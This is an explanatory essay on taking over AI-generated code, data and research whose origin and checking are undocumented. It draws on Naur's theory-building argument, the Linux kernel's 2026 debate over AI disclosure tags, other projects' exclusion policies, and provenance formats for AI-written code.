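# Inheriting unverified AI-generated code, datasets and research

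## What it means to inherit unverified AI-generated work

Inheriting unverified AI-generated work means taking over code, data or research results that an AI model made in whole or in part, without a reliable account of which parts the model made or whether anyone checked them. It happens when staff leave, when one company buys another, when a project builds on a public repository or a published dataset, and sometimes when a team returns to its own work from a year ago.

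Suppose a team of four takes over a system for forecasting demand for hospital beds. The team receives a repository of 60,000 lines of code, a dataset of 40,000 labeled patient notes, and a spreadsheet of experiments in which one forecasting method beats another by three percentage points. About a fifth of the recorded code changes are attributed to an AI assistant. The rest are attributed to two engineers who have left and who used the same assistant. The dataset comes with a note that reads "labels reviewed", with no record of who reviewed them or whether the reviewer was a person. The script behind the spreadsheet still runs, but its results no longer quite match those in the spreadsheet. The hospital wants a change to the system by the end of the month.

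The repository, the dataset and the spreadsheet are all artifacts, meaning work products that one party can hand to another. An artifact is inherited if the person who must use or maintain it neither made it nor watched it being made, as is the case for these four people. It is AI-involved if a model generated or substantially changed any part of it. An artifact's provenance is the history of who or what made it, from what, when and how. A provenance record is any of this information kept with the artifact. The names on the code changes are a provenance record, but they give rather little of the history.

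Verification means checking that an artifact does what it should, whoever made it, for example by comparing the forecasts with last year's bed counts. In a review, somebody reads a change and accepts it or sends it back, usually before it joins the rest of the work. The reviewer may verify a great deal or only skim, and the approval looks the same either way. An audit is a systematic check of existing artifacts, usually by people who did not make them. The hospital team arrived too late for review, so it has to decide how much of an audit it can do.

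### Origin and correctness

Knowing who or what produced an artifact is not enough to tell whether it works, because people and models can both write correct or incorrect formulas.

*Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) describes how GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, replaced a number in a script in Intel's librealsense project with a named constant that it never defined. Any run that reached that line would have stopped with an error. The change carried Copilot's name from the start, but the fault remained for over three weeks until a maintainer defined the constant.

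Code can also be reviewed when its author is unknown. According to a footnote in *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the company's system for attributing code to Claude has gaps, so some lines have no established author. An automated reviewer, itself a version of Claude, still checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws before they join the codebase.

Extractor, a 21,000-line tool that recovers data formats from compiled Apple software, is an example of work with a known origin and a real check behind it. Leith (2026) published its full development history in *Between the Commits*. Claude wrote all of the code and a suite of 1,467 tests.

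| | Someone or something checked the work | No sign of a check |
|---|---|---|
| **Origin known** | Extractor: all by Claude, with a large test suite | The librealsense change: labelled as Copilot's, with a constant that did not exist |
| **Origin unknown** | Lines at Anthropic that its attribution system misses, but that passed automated review | The hospital team's spreadsheet: no author, no run logs, numbers that do not quite match |

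The left-hand column is generous, because Claude wrote Extractor's tests as well as its code, and a model that misunderstands a task can write the same misunderstanding into both. A check that left no record is also about as useful as no check to people who inherit the work, because they cannot tell what it covered. Although the questions are separate, the answer to one can still help with another. If models make recognisable kinds of mistakes, knowing which files a model wrote would help the hospital team decide where to look first.

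### Some technical basics

Most software teams keep their code in Git, a system that stores every version. A commit is one recorded change, with an author, a date and a message. Some AI tools add a line to the message naming themselves as co-author, but others leave no trace. Some projects, including the Linux kernel, have rules on disclosing AI help. Liu and colleagues point out that AI-written and human-written code are often mixed in the same file, with no reliable record of which is which.

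Git can also produce a line history, a list of the commits that touched a given line, back to the one that introduced it. This doesn't reliably show whether a model wrote the line, because an engineer who pastes in a model's answer and commits it appears as its author. A trace log is more informative. It records the steps an AI system took while making an artifact, including prompts, commands and intermediate results. For coding assistants, it is usually a session transcript.

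A training corpus is the collection of examples a model learns from. Synthetic data is training or research data produced by a model rather than collected from people or measurements. Synthetic and collected data mix easily, since a corpus gathered from the web includes AI-written pages. A single record can also contain both. For example, the hospital's notes may be real and their labels synthetic.

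Static analysis tools look for faults in a program without running it. Liu and colleagues ran three of them on the files in each AI-labelled commit, just before and just after the change. They counted a fault as introduced by the commit only if it was absent before and was on a line the commit had altered. This method ties a fault to its source quite precisely, but it catches only faults visible in the text of the code. A static analyser would flag an undefined constant in the hospital's code but miss a formula that counts discharged patients as still occupying beds.

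Two numbers describe how well any check of this sort performs. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that it finds, and the false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases that it wrongly flags. How much a flag means depends on both, and also on how common the true cases are. If a proportion *p* of files are faulty, the sensitivity is *s* and the false-positive rate is *f*, then the share of flagged files that really are faulty is

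*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

If 100 of 1,000 files are faulty, a check with a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 10% flags 80 faulty files and 90 sound ones, so slightly less than half of the flagged files are faulty. If only 10 are faulty, the check flags 8 of them and 99 sound ones, so about 7% of the flagged files are faulty. The same arithmetic applies to tools that try to detect whether a model wrote something.

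Published figures often give a reviewer's sensitivity or its false-positive rate, but not both. Anthropic ran its automated reviewer over every past change and found that it would have flagged about one in three of the bugs that had caused incidents on its claude.ai website. This figure approximates the reviewer's sensitivity on a hard set of bugs, since engineers had already missed them. Anthropic doesn't give a false-positive rate.

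### How this differs from ordinary legacy work

Engineers have always inherited code from people who left no notes. Much of the hospital team's trouble is ordinary for legacy code, including the missing tests, the dead files and the colleague who has moved to another city.

AI has raised the ratio of output to human attention. In a public repository holding a C compiler that Anthropic had Claude write, Claude made 3,957 commits and added nearly half a million lines within a few weeks. Liu and colleagues doubt that all code arriving at such a rate gets a thorough human review. Careful-looking work is also less useful as evidence. Detailed comments and a tidy structure used to take somebody hours, so they were a weak sign that somebody had thought about the problem. Now a model can add them to good and bad code alike in almost no human time.

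If the hospital team has questions about the code, it could call the two engineers, but they might well reply that the assistant wrote that part and it seemed to work. In one respect, though, the team is better off than if it had inherited old human code, because a coding assistant records its every step and remark by default, which nobody ever did for a programmer over several weeks.

### Naur's argument

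Naur (1985) argued in *Programming as Theory Building* that the main product of programming is the programmers' understanding, which is lost when a program changes hands. The program text and its documentation are secondary. Naur called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense: someone who has a theory of an activity can carry it out and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

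His main example concerns a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run. Group A built one that worked very well. Group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language, so group A gave them the annotated program text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice. In several major cases, group B still proposed patches that ignored facilities the documentation discussed at length and would have destroyed the design's power and simplicity. Members of group A saw this instantly and offered simple solutions within the existing structure. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without that guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

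Naur held that the programmers' knowledge goes beyond any documentation in at least three ways. They can explain how each part of the program corresponds to something in the world, they can say why each part is as it is, and they can respond well to a demand for change because they see how it resembles what the program already does. The third ability matters most to Naur's argument. He thought that recognising such a resemblance is like recognising a face or a tune, and that nobody can reduce it to written criteria. If he was right, better documentation would not have solved group B's problems.

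Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves. A dead program may keep running and giving useful results, and its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a modification and nobody can respond intelligently. He called rebuilding the theory from the documentation alone "strictly impossible". A new team can at best construct a different theory, which takes considerable effort and may not fit the program text. Naur advised discarding the old text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh. He thought the need to revive a dead program would rarely arise, since it was hardly conceivable that anyone would hand one to people with no link to its authors.

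If a model wrote a program and no person ever built a theory of it, the program was dead in Naur's sense from its first run, and there is no group A to consult. The advice to start again is also somewhat less useful, because a team that has a second model rewrite the program without following what the model does will still have a program that nobody understands.

Someone has probably had the theory more often than the share of AI-written lines suggests. Extractor's user wrote no code but gave 678 instructions, and about a quarter of what those instructions asked for was an explanation of the project, compared with 8% in an earlier study of chat-based programming. Someone who works like this may know very well what the program is for but only partly understand why each part is the way it is. The two engineers who left the hospital system may have understood it about as well.

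Naur's evidence was a couple of cases from his own experience or from people close to the work, and group B did end up with the compiler it wanted. "Strictly impossible" is a philosophical claim about what can be put into words. The cases support the weaker claim that documentation was not enough for these programmers on these systems.

### Can a transcript or another model supply the explanation?

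The natural reply to Naur is that AI-written code need not lose its theory the way human-written code does. The transcript records what the user asked for, what the model tried and the reasons it gave. If the transcript leaves something out, another model can read the code and answer questions about it at any time.

Leith's study offers some evidence, although it does not discuss Naur. Leith divided Extractor's code into 1,848 small blocks and traced each one through its line history to the commit that created it. The tracing tool could follow code even where someone had moved it and broken Git's line history, and it left under 2% of blocks unresolved. The transcripts then provided the discussion that led to a commit. A newcomer to Extractor can therefore usually find out what prompted a given piece of code, which is more than most human projects offer.

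Claude's explanations were good but not dependable. Leith had two AI models from competing companies check several thousand of Claude's statements to the user against the code and the later history. A person rechecked 400 of the verdicts and mostly agreed. By Claude's scoring, which the other model's closely matched, simple factual statements were right 94.3% of the time, explanations of how existing code worked 91.1%, and diagnoses of the cause of a problem 89.3%. Between a fifth and a quarter of full responses contained at least one error. In one, Claude correctly named the nine data fields that a change had affected but misidentified the part of the program that handled them. If errors are independent, a newcomer who needs five explanations of existing code would get five correct ones about 63% of the time.

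These results come from one project in a favourable setting, where the same user stayed throughout and Claude was explaining code it was working on. A model given the hospital's repository with no prior context, after both engineers have left, may do worse. Some of Extractor's own transcripts were lost because the software deletes them after 30 days by default, and Leith found out too late.

The figures also don't measure the ability that mattered most to Naur, which was keeping a program's design intact as it changes. Leith counted a proposal for fixing or changing the code as successful if it was adopted and worked. By that measure, 79.4% of Claude's proposals succeeded, or about 93% excluding those the user simply chose not to adopt. Group B's patches might have passed the same test. Group A objected to their effect on the design, which showed fully only after ten years of further changes.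 The reply is therefore a good answer to the claim that explanations cannot be recovered, but it is still an open question whether a model working from records can preserve a design over years of changes, and no AI-written codebase is old enough to show it.

### The scale in late 2026

The leading AI laboratories now attribute most of their own code to models. Anthropic said Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), filed on October 26 ahead of a stock-market listing, raised the figure to over 90% of September's code contributions, according to the summary in Amplifying's *Claude Code*, a page that tracks the product. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, with engineers approving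 all of it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said AI writes roughly 80% of the company's code and added that it is hard to know what percentage it doesn't write, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026).

These numbers measure different things. Anthropic's May figure covers lines merged to production that its system can trace to Claude, and the company's leaders have estimated 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included. Brockman's is a round estimate. Nobody has measured the share across the software industry, and Google's series, one of the best known, may be ending. By October, *Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reported Pichai as saying that the percentage was no longer relevant at Google, which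 now tracks productivity and quality.

Anthropic said in September that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, up from none in February (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, Associated Press). "Leading" here means completing most of a task from a general instruction, under human supervision. About 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company in August.

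Human checking has not kept pace with AI-generated work. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) followed 718 firms as they adopted AI coding tools. After firms brought in agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Anthropic also names human review as its new bottleneck. Its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.

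## Three views of what an inheriting team should do

People who take over AI-made work hold roughly three views on how much its origin should matter. On the recording view, whoever makes the work should record AI involvement at the time, because later users will need to know. On the artifact view, users should judge the work itself regardless of its origin, and a named person should answer for it. On the exclusion view, AI-made work stays out unless somebody specifically clears it.

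Supporters of the recording view would tell the hospital team to gather every surviving record, start with the changes attributed to the assistant, and label whatever the team adds from now on. Supporters of the artifact view would ignore the attributions and test the parts the hospital depends on most, such as the bed counts. Supporters of the exclusion view would treat anything the assistant may have written as unfit for use until someone cleared it. That could mean nearly the whole repository, since the two departed engineers used the same assistant.

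The main example here is a 2026 dispute among developers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on Android phones and most web servers. They disagreed about what contributors should declare, not what successors should do. The dispute is still relevant to successors because the kernel is 35 years old, and many of its maintainers look after code that somebody else wrote and have to do without whatever contributors leave out of the record.

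### The kernel's rule on AI help

Each change to the kernel carries a Signed-off-by line with a person's name. By adding it, the person certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, which states that they wrote the change or otherwise have the right to submit it under an open-source licence. The certificate doesn't cover whether the code works.

The kernel's senior maintainers agreed at their 2025 summit that AI help needed some guidance, and the developer Sasha Levin wrote it. Levin's patch, *docs: add AI Coding Assistants documentation*, barred AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, because only a human can legally make that certification. The human submitter had to review all AI-generated code, check its licensing and take full responsibility for it. The patch also asked contributors who had used AI to add an Assisted-by line naming the tool and the exact model version, such as "Claude:claude-3-opus".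 The stated purpose was to "track the evolving role of AI in the development process".

Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, told the mailing list he would apply the patch if nobody screamed, and about two weeks later he reported that nobody had. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still makes the final decisions about the kernel, merged it on February 10, 2026, according to the file's history log. It's FOSS reported in *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* that it shipped with Linux 7.0 without any commitment to enforce it.

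The Signed-off-by line names a person who is responsible for the change, whatever produced it, which is all that is required under the artifact view. The dispute was almost entirely about the Assisted-by line, which records the change's origin.

### The case for recording origin

On July 1, senior developer Christian Brauner (2026) asked in the patch proposal *coding-assistants* why the kernel needed a record of which assistant somebody had used. Corbet (2026), replying the same day, recalled two reasons from the earlier discussions. Developers could find the commits that a model's output might have tainted if a copyright ruling went against that model, or if it turned out to be prone to some type of security flaw. He added that he couldn't guess whether the record would ever prove useful for either purpose.

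Car makers keep batch numbers for much the same reason. A fault in a part may be discovered years after the car left the factory, and the maker then needs a list of the cars that contain it. Even a careful reviewer cannot do this job in advance, because nobody knows about the ruling or the flaw on the day of the review. A list of AI-generated work also has to name the AI model and version, because a team that learns of a weakness in one version of one assistant gains little from a list of everything any AI touched.

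Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable releases, wanted the information much sooner. Kroah-Hartman (2026) wrote on July 2 that he didn't care about statistics. The tag helped him answer the question "how do I review this patch". He didn't care about the model's name either, and had told contributors to make one up if they liked. Another developer, Laurent Pinchart, used the information to decide how to review a patch and how urgently. Pinchart didn't need a tag for this, only a readable statement when the patch arrived.

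A record can also settle arguments about AI's effect on a project. In September Torvalds joked that AI was an easy thing to blame for an unusually large test release, Linux 7.3-rc2. Constantin (2026), in *Torvalds blames AI for Linux 7.3-rc2, mostly in jest*, pointed out that the kernel already had a tag people could use to check. Many contributors left the tag out, though, so a count would have given only a minimum.

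An older argument for caring about tools comes from Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix. His Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), described a way to hide a back door where no reader of the source code could find it. A compiler for the language C is usually written in C, so an older compiler has to translate each new version. Thompson first altered a compiler's source so that whenever it translated the Unix login program, it added a second password known to him. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so he added another alteration that made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it translated a compiler. After translating this source once and installing the result, he could delete both alterations from the source. The source code of both the login program and the compiler was then clean, but every compiler built from that clean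 source would still insert the back door and pass both alterations on to its successor.

Thompson concluded, "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." He thought that no amount of scrutinizing source code would help, and that the same trick could be used at a lower level, even in a computer's hardware.

The lecture partly supports the recording view. It shows that inspecting an artifact can miss a fault that came from the tool that made it. But Thompson's back door was invisible because it appeared only in the compiled program, which people rarely read. A coding assistant writes source code, so any flaw it introduces is visible to a skilled enough reader. The hospital's 40,000 labels are a closer parallel because each label may look reasonable, and the fault may show only in the pattern across thousands of them.

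David A. Wheeler's 2009 dissertation recommended defending against Thompson's trick by compiling the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler, using the result to compile the same source again, and comparing the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. If the two match, and the unrelated compiler isn't compromised in the same way, the suspect compiler contains nothing that its source doesn't. The comparison requires a record of exactly which source and settings produced the suspect compiler.

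### The case for judging the work itself

Brauner thought the model names had turned the kernel's history into free advertising for AI companies. He saw no use for the information, and he noticed that few people outside the core group disclosed their AI use. He would have preferred to drop the requirement. The next day Jeff Layton proposed dropping it, in a patch that Lever (2026) quoted in reply. Layton gave much the same reasons and called the data "flawed at best".

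The advertising complaint is easy to meet, because a tag can mark AI help without naming a company. Missing tags are a bigger problem. Corbet counted 706 commits with the tag in 7.2-rc1, the first test release of Linux 7.2, or about 5% of the total, and asked what people thought the real figure was. Suppose AI helped with a share *u* of all commits and contributors correctly tagged a share *t*. A search for the tag then finds *t*/*u* of the AI-assisted commits. Among the untagged commits, the share that had AI help is

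(*u* − *t*) / (1 − *t*).

If 5% of commits are tagged as AI-assisted (*t*) and 10% had AI help (*u*), a search for tags finds half of the AI-assisted commits. If *u* is 50%, the search finds a tenth of them, and about 47% of the untagged commits also had AI help. In the second case, an inheriting team would learn almost nothing from a missing tag.

Contributors had several reasons for leaving it out. In Corbet's experience (2026), many didn't know the rule. Kroah-Hartman knew of companies that refused to let developers show a model's name. Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), noted that some developers might be using unreleased models whose names were not public. Better publicity would help contributors who didn't know the rule, and a generic tag would help those who couldn't name their model, but neither would address people who would rather not say.

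Torvalds (2026) had made this last point on January 7, before the rule was merged. Lorenzo Stoakes, another maintainer, had argued that calling language models "just another tool" amounted to claiming that the kernel was immune to AI slop (careless machine-made patches). Torvalds replied that people who send slop will never label it, so "the documentation is for good actors". He wanted a "just a tool" statement because he didn't want the kernel's documentation to side with either people who expect AI to be a disaster or people who expect it to revolutionise software engineering.

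If, as Torvalds's point suggests, careful contributors add the tag and careless ones don't, the tagged commits may well be better than the untagged AI-assisted ones. A team that inherited the code and inspected the tagged commits first would then be starting with the code that needs inspection less.

By July Torvalds was more emphatic. He wrote that "AI is a tool, just like other tools we use", and invited anyone who disagreed to copy the code and start their own project, or walk away (Willison, 2026). In the same message, he wrote that decisions about the kernel rest mainly on technical merit and not on "fear of new tools", which Windows Central also reported. In October he compared restricting AI to forbidding compilers and making developers write machine-level code by hand to prove that they understood it.

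The compiler comparison is a good argument against banning AI-generated code but a weaker one against recording which tool produced it. Developers do record the compiler, and a running Linux kernel reports which version built it. Programmers who use a compiler also keep the source and can compile it again, whereas those who use a language model usually keep the output and discard the prompt, which might produce different code the next time anyway. Christoph Hellwig (2026) made a related point in July. The attributions he found useful were for tools that make mechanical edits across many files, where people include the script in the commit message. A later reader can rerun that script and compare the results, but can't do so with only a model's name.

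Some developers wanted a more informative record instead of none. David Hildenbrand (2026) thought that how much somebody had relied on a model mattered much more than which model they had used. His examples ranged from translating a commit message to "everything and I have no clue what any in here does". Konstantin Ryabitsev had already instructed his own assistant to add a note such as "design, codegen, tests". These notes would help an inheriting team a good deal, since a model that only translated the commit message can't have broken the code. But they depend on contributors admitting when a model did everything and they don't understand the result.

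The artifact view requires someone to judge the work, and Torvalds soon provided a test case. In October he posted ten patches for an old slowdown that occurs when many processors read the same file. According to The New Stack, as relayed by Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026), Claude Code wrote the code, its tests and a first draft of the documentation, then checked its own work as Torvalds directed. Torvalds himself measured a 23-fold speedup on an artificial benchmark, but said no real workload would gain that much. Reviewers then found a race condition, a fault that appears only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, and raised concerns about how the kernel would free memory. Torvalds handed further development to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same slowdown before.

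Most of this followed the artifact view. A named person put forward the work, and reviewers found a subtle fault by examining it. But the reviewers knew that Claude had written the code, so the episode isn't evidence that origin didn't affect how they read it. Patches rarely get as much attention as one from Torvalds, and few teams that inherit AI-written code include someone who already understands the problem it solves.

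The kernel project also checks changes in ways that don't depend on who or what wrote them. The developer Jakub Kicinski said in August that the project had secured a budget for AI review and was running several leading models on each patch (Posch, 2026, *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*). This may be the most useful part of the artifact view for the hospital team, because the team can run such a review on inherited code without knowing its history.

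The other part, a named human who answers for the work, is harder to inherit. Torvalds told this year's summit that it was time to make it harder for new people to contribute, according to a report by the Linux news site LWN quoted in LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026). That makes sense if maintainers will rely on the person instead of on information about the tool, because they then need to know the person. The two engineers named in the hospital's repository have left.

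### How the kernel gave up the tag

On July 22 Corbet (2026), in *coding-assistants*, circulated a version of Brauner's patch that shortened the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". He was nervous about applying it without a consensus, and asked whether the change would satisfy at least one maintainer who had been stripping the tags from patches before accepting them. By August 10 the development version of *AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation, included the shorter tag.

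This change gave up both uses that Corbet had listed three weeks earlier. The tag could no longer identify one model's commits after a ruling against that model, or after the discovery that it tended to produce a certain security flaw. The tag could still be used to find all tagged AI-assisted commits, which would be enough if a ruling covered every model. It also still met Kroah-Hartman's need, because he only wanted to know that a model had helped.

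At their summit in Prague on October 8, the maintainers agreed to stop requiring even the shorter tag. Levin, who had written the original rule, sent the patch to remove the requirement, and Kroah-Hartman now supported the change. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3 up to its seventh release candidate had the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much wider. The share had doubled since July, but that could mean that more people were using AI or that more of them were admitting it.

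Pinchart objected that the community should still state formally what it expected, though he granted that some developers would always cheat, according to OpenNET's *Линус Торвальдс раскритиковал предвзятое отношение к AI-инструментам* (2026). Torvalds replied that the kernel would not make "stupid rules" about tools and that he expected people to understand what they were doing. This doesn't quite address Pinchart's point, because a rule that people should disclose their tools doesn't forbid using them, and many rules that nobody can fully enforce still change what honest people do.

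Removal was still a proposal when Linuxiac wrote on October 16. By November 5 the kernel's published documentation no longer had a section on attribution. It still banned AI agents from adding Signed-off-by and required the human submitter to review the code.

The maintainers still wanted to know about AI help. According to LWN's account of the summit, as LPAR quotes it, they wanted contributors to explain how they had made a patch, but in the cover letter instead of the permanent changelog. A cover letter is the email that introduces a set of patches. Git does not normally store it with the code, so a later maintainer would have to find it in the mailing-list archive.

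| Use of the record | Tag with model name | "Assisted-by: LLM" | Cover letter only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find one model's commits after a ruling or a newly found flaw | Yes, where people used the tag | No | Only by searching old emails, and only if they name the model |
| Find all AI-assisted commits | Yes, where people used the tag | Yes, where people used the tag | Only by searching old emails |
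| Help a reviewer decide how to read a patch | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Measure AI's share of the work | A minimum | A minimum | Hardly |

The outcome suits somebody reviewing a patch this week but gives much less help to somebody who inherits the file in five years. LPAR, a personal blog strongly opposed to the change, complains that if serious defects turn up, it will be hard to tell whether AI-generated code introduced them. That is true, but perhaps only a small fraction of AI-assisted commits were tagged, so nobody could tell very reliably before either.

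Under the current kernel documentation, an AI assistant that finds and fixes a bug has to try to reproduce the bug, build the fix and test it. If it can't do one of these things, it has to say so explicitly. The kernel project has dropped its permanent record of origin but asks for a record of verification, at least for this kind of fix. A team deciding which of two old fixes to recheck would probably rather know that nobody had tested one of them than that a model had written it.

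### The case for keeping AI-made work out

Many other projects have taken the opposite approach to the kernel's. Posch writes that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions, but gives no count. System76, a computer maker, recently banned AI-generated content from its COSMIC desktop, according to a ZDNet report relayed by Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds On Why AI Works For Him* (2026).

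Two older policies show how such a rule can work. In April 2024 the council of Gentoo, a version of Linux that users largely compile for themselves, "expressly forbade" contributions made with the help of AI language tools. It cited concerns about copyright, quality and ethics, and said it could reconsider if someone made the case for a tool that avoided all three. In May 2024 NetBSD, a Unix-like operating system, extended its rule against "tainted" code, meaning code whose licence or authorship might not allow NetBSD to distribute it. It presumed that code from a language model was tainted, and required developers to get written approval from the project's core team before committing it.

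NetBSD's rule is a presumption that can be overturned, so it suits uncertain cases better than a flat ban. It also rests on the exclusion view's best argument, that some faults don't show in the code. A reviewer can test whether a function works but not whether it closely copies a program they have never seen. Better review therefore doesn't resolve the worry about copyright, though it may resolve the one about quality.

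Reviewers' time is another reason for exclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* reports that one reviewer of the kernel's memory-management code stepped down over the flood of AI patches, and its headline quotes the reviewer as saying that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". Suppose a useful patch saves a project five hours of work and a review takes one hour. Reviewing a class of patches is then worthwhile only if more than one in five is useful. A project with few reviewers could reasonably refuse a whole class below that threshold, even though it would lose some good patches. It would need a quick way to recognise the class, which is difficult when contributors can leave out that they used AI.

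Torvalds's remark that slop comes unlabelled therefore counts against bans at least as much as against tags. A ban may be worse here, because it gives honest contributors a reason not to disclose that they used AI. It still has some effect on people who follow rules, and it lets a maintainer reject an obvious violation without a long argument.

Bans also cover only a project's own work. Michał Górny, the developer who proposed Gentoo's ban, said it concerned Gentoo's own content and that Gentoo could do little about the outside projects it packages. The Linux kernel is one of those projects, so Gentoo's users still run AI-assisted code. An inheriting team is in a similar position because it already has the code and can't refuse it, only discard it or hold it back. For the hospital team, the practical version of the exclusion view would be to leave the old system running, refuse to build on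 uncleared parts, and clear the parts that this month's change will touch.

### The same views of datasets and research

For datasets, the recording view holds that each record should be marked to show whether a person or a model produced it, and which model. If the hospital learned that a certain model tended to mislabel notes about patients with dementia, the team could then find and relabel that model's share. They couldn't do this if the only record was "Labels reviewed". Under the artifact view, the team would have clinicians label a few hundred notes afresh and compare their answers with the inherited ones, or train a forecasting model on the dataset and test it on real admissions. This works well for faults that are common or that somebody thought to test for. It may miss a fault in a small group of patients, because the sample might include only two or three of them.

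Exclusion is appealing for data because synthetic text can distort what a dataset is supposed to measure. In 2024, Robyn Speer stopped updating wordfreq, a dataset of how often people use words in many languages, because generative AI had polluted the web text it drew on. Its data ends in 2021. Checking individual sentences would not have helped, since even a fluent and correct sentence from a model is not evidence of how people write. Keeping only material from before a certain date is also one of the few exclusion rules that don't depend on contributors being honest, though the material gets older every year.

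Research publishing had a similar dispute a few years before the kernel did. In January 2023 the journal *Nature* announced that it would not accept a language model as an author, because an author has to be accountable for the work. It asked researchers who had used one to say so in the paper. Both rules closely resemble the kernel's original rules on Signed-off-by and Assisted-by. The International Conference on Machine Learning banned model-generated text from papers in 2023, except where the text was part of an experiment. By 2025 it allowed authors to use AI and held them responsible for everything in the paper, which is close to the policy the kernel eventually adopted.

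The artifact view works best for a proof that a computer can check line by line. Such a proof is valid whoever wrote it, and a reader needs to confirm only that it proves the intended statement. The view works much less well for the hospital's spreadsheet. The team can rerun the script to see whether it gets the same numbers, but to learn how many other comparisons somebody tried before choosing the one that favoured the new method, it would need a trace log or the memory of whoever ran the experiments.

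### Where the views disagree about facts

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as whether it is fair to make newcomers prove themselves. Much of it turns on factual questions, and the answers may differ between code, data and research:

- Can people record origin reliably when they make the work, and if they don't, can anyone recover it later? The recording view needs one of the two. So does most of the exclusion view, because a team can't keep out what it can't recognise.
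- Does AI-made work have distinctive faults, and do the faults differ from one model to another? If AI-assisted patches fail in the same ways and as often as other patches, Kroah-Hartman's signal gives him no reason to review them differently. If models all fail alike, Corbet's search for one model's security flaws loses its point, although his copyright reason survives.
- Does inspection find the faults that matter? The artifact view depends on this more than the others do. The answer may be yes for an undefined constant and no for copied code or a skewed dataset.
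- How much does an audit cost, compared with replacing the work or living with its faults? A cheap and thorough audit would make records of origin much less valuable. When a team can check only a twentieth of what it inherits, even a poor clue about where to look may be worth having.
- Does a named person's responsibility still count for anything once that person has left? A signature may make its author more careful on the day, but the people who inherit the work also need someone who can answer questions about it or fix it.

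## What provenance records contain and how they get lost

A team that starts today can record the origin of its AI-made work in great detail with little effort. Keeping the record attached to the work is harder, because people edit, combine and copy code and data, often without bringing the record along. The table lists the main kinds of record, roughly from the easiest to make to the most complete.

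| Record | Question it answers | Cost | Who can omit or falsify it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag on a commit | Did a model help with this change? | One line of text | The contributor |
| Line-level attribution | Which lines did a model write, and in which session? | A tool on every developer's machine | Anyone who works without the tool or can edit its records |
| Saved trace log | What did the user ask for, and what did the model try? | Storage and some privacy | Whoever holds the log |
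| Signed build attestation | Did this process turn these inputs into this output? | A controlled build system and a well-guarded key | Whoever runs the system or steals the key |
| Bill of materials | Which components or datasets went into this product? | An update at every change | The supplier, unless an independent system writes the list |

### Tags on commits

QEMU, an open-source hardware emulator, has the AI write the tag that discloses its help. QEMU's *CLAUDE.md*, an instruction file for the coding assistant, gives Claude the exact format, such as "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-4-6". This helps contributors who don't know the rule, as many kernel contributors didn't, but any contributor can still delete the line.

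Without the tag, a dispute about origin may be impossible to settle. *Agent or Human?* (2026) describes how the maintainer of an open-source media player rejected a change as probably AI-generated. The contributor said they had used AI only for autocompletion, and the available evidence could not show who was right.

Searching commit messages for the names of AI tools is a poor substitute for provenance records. *The AI Attribution Paradox* (2025) classified 13,617 commits that mentioned such a tool, and only 32% credited AI with any of the work. The rest named a tool for other reasons, as in "add Copilot support", a change that a person could have written unaided.

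A tag also gives no detail about what the model did. *Documenting AI-generated code commits* (2026) proposes adding a set of lines to each commit message, including the tool's name. AI systems rarely supply this information in a standard form, so developers would have to add the lines themselves and would probably leave more out.

### Agent Trace and line-level attribution

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, proposed a common format for recording who or what wrote each line. Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) dates from January and is still a request for comments, at version 0.1.0. Suppose an engineer on the hospital system had Claude write lines 42 to 58 of the file that counts occupied beds. Besides an ID, a time and the version of the format, the record might contain these values:

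| Field | Example | Meaning | Required? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version control reference | Git, commit 4e7a… | The version of the code in which the line numbers hold | No |
| Tool | Cursor 2.4.0 | The program the engineer was using | No |
| File | src/beds.py | Where the code is | Yes |
| Line range | 42–58 | Which lines the conversation produced | Yes |
| Conversation | A link to the saved session | Where to read the prompts | No |
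| Contributor | ai | One of human, ai, mixed or unknown | No |
| Model | anthropic/claude-opus-4-5-20251101 | The exact model version | No |
| Content hash | murmur3:9f2e8a1b | A short fingerprint of the lines, for finding them if they move | No |

A record can therefore meet the specification without naming a commit, a tool or a model. Without the commit, the record soon becomes useless. If somebody adds ten lines at the top of the file, the bed count moves to lines 52 to 68, and the record points to the wrong code.

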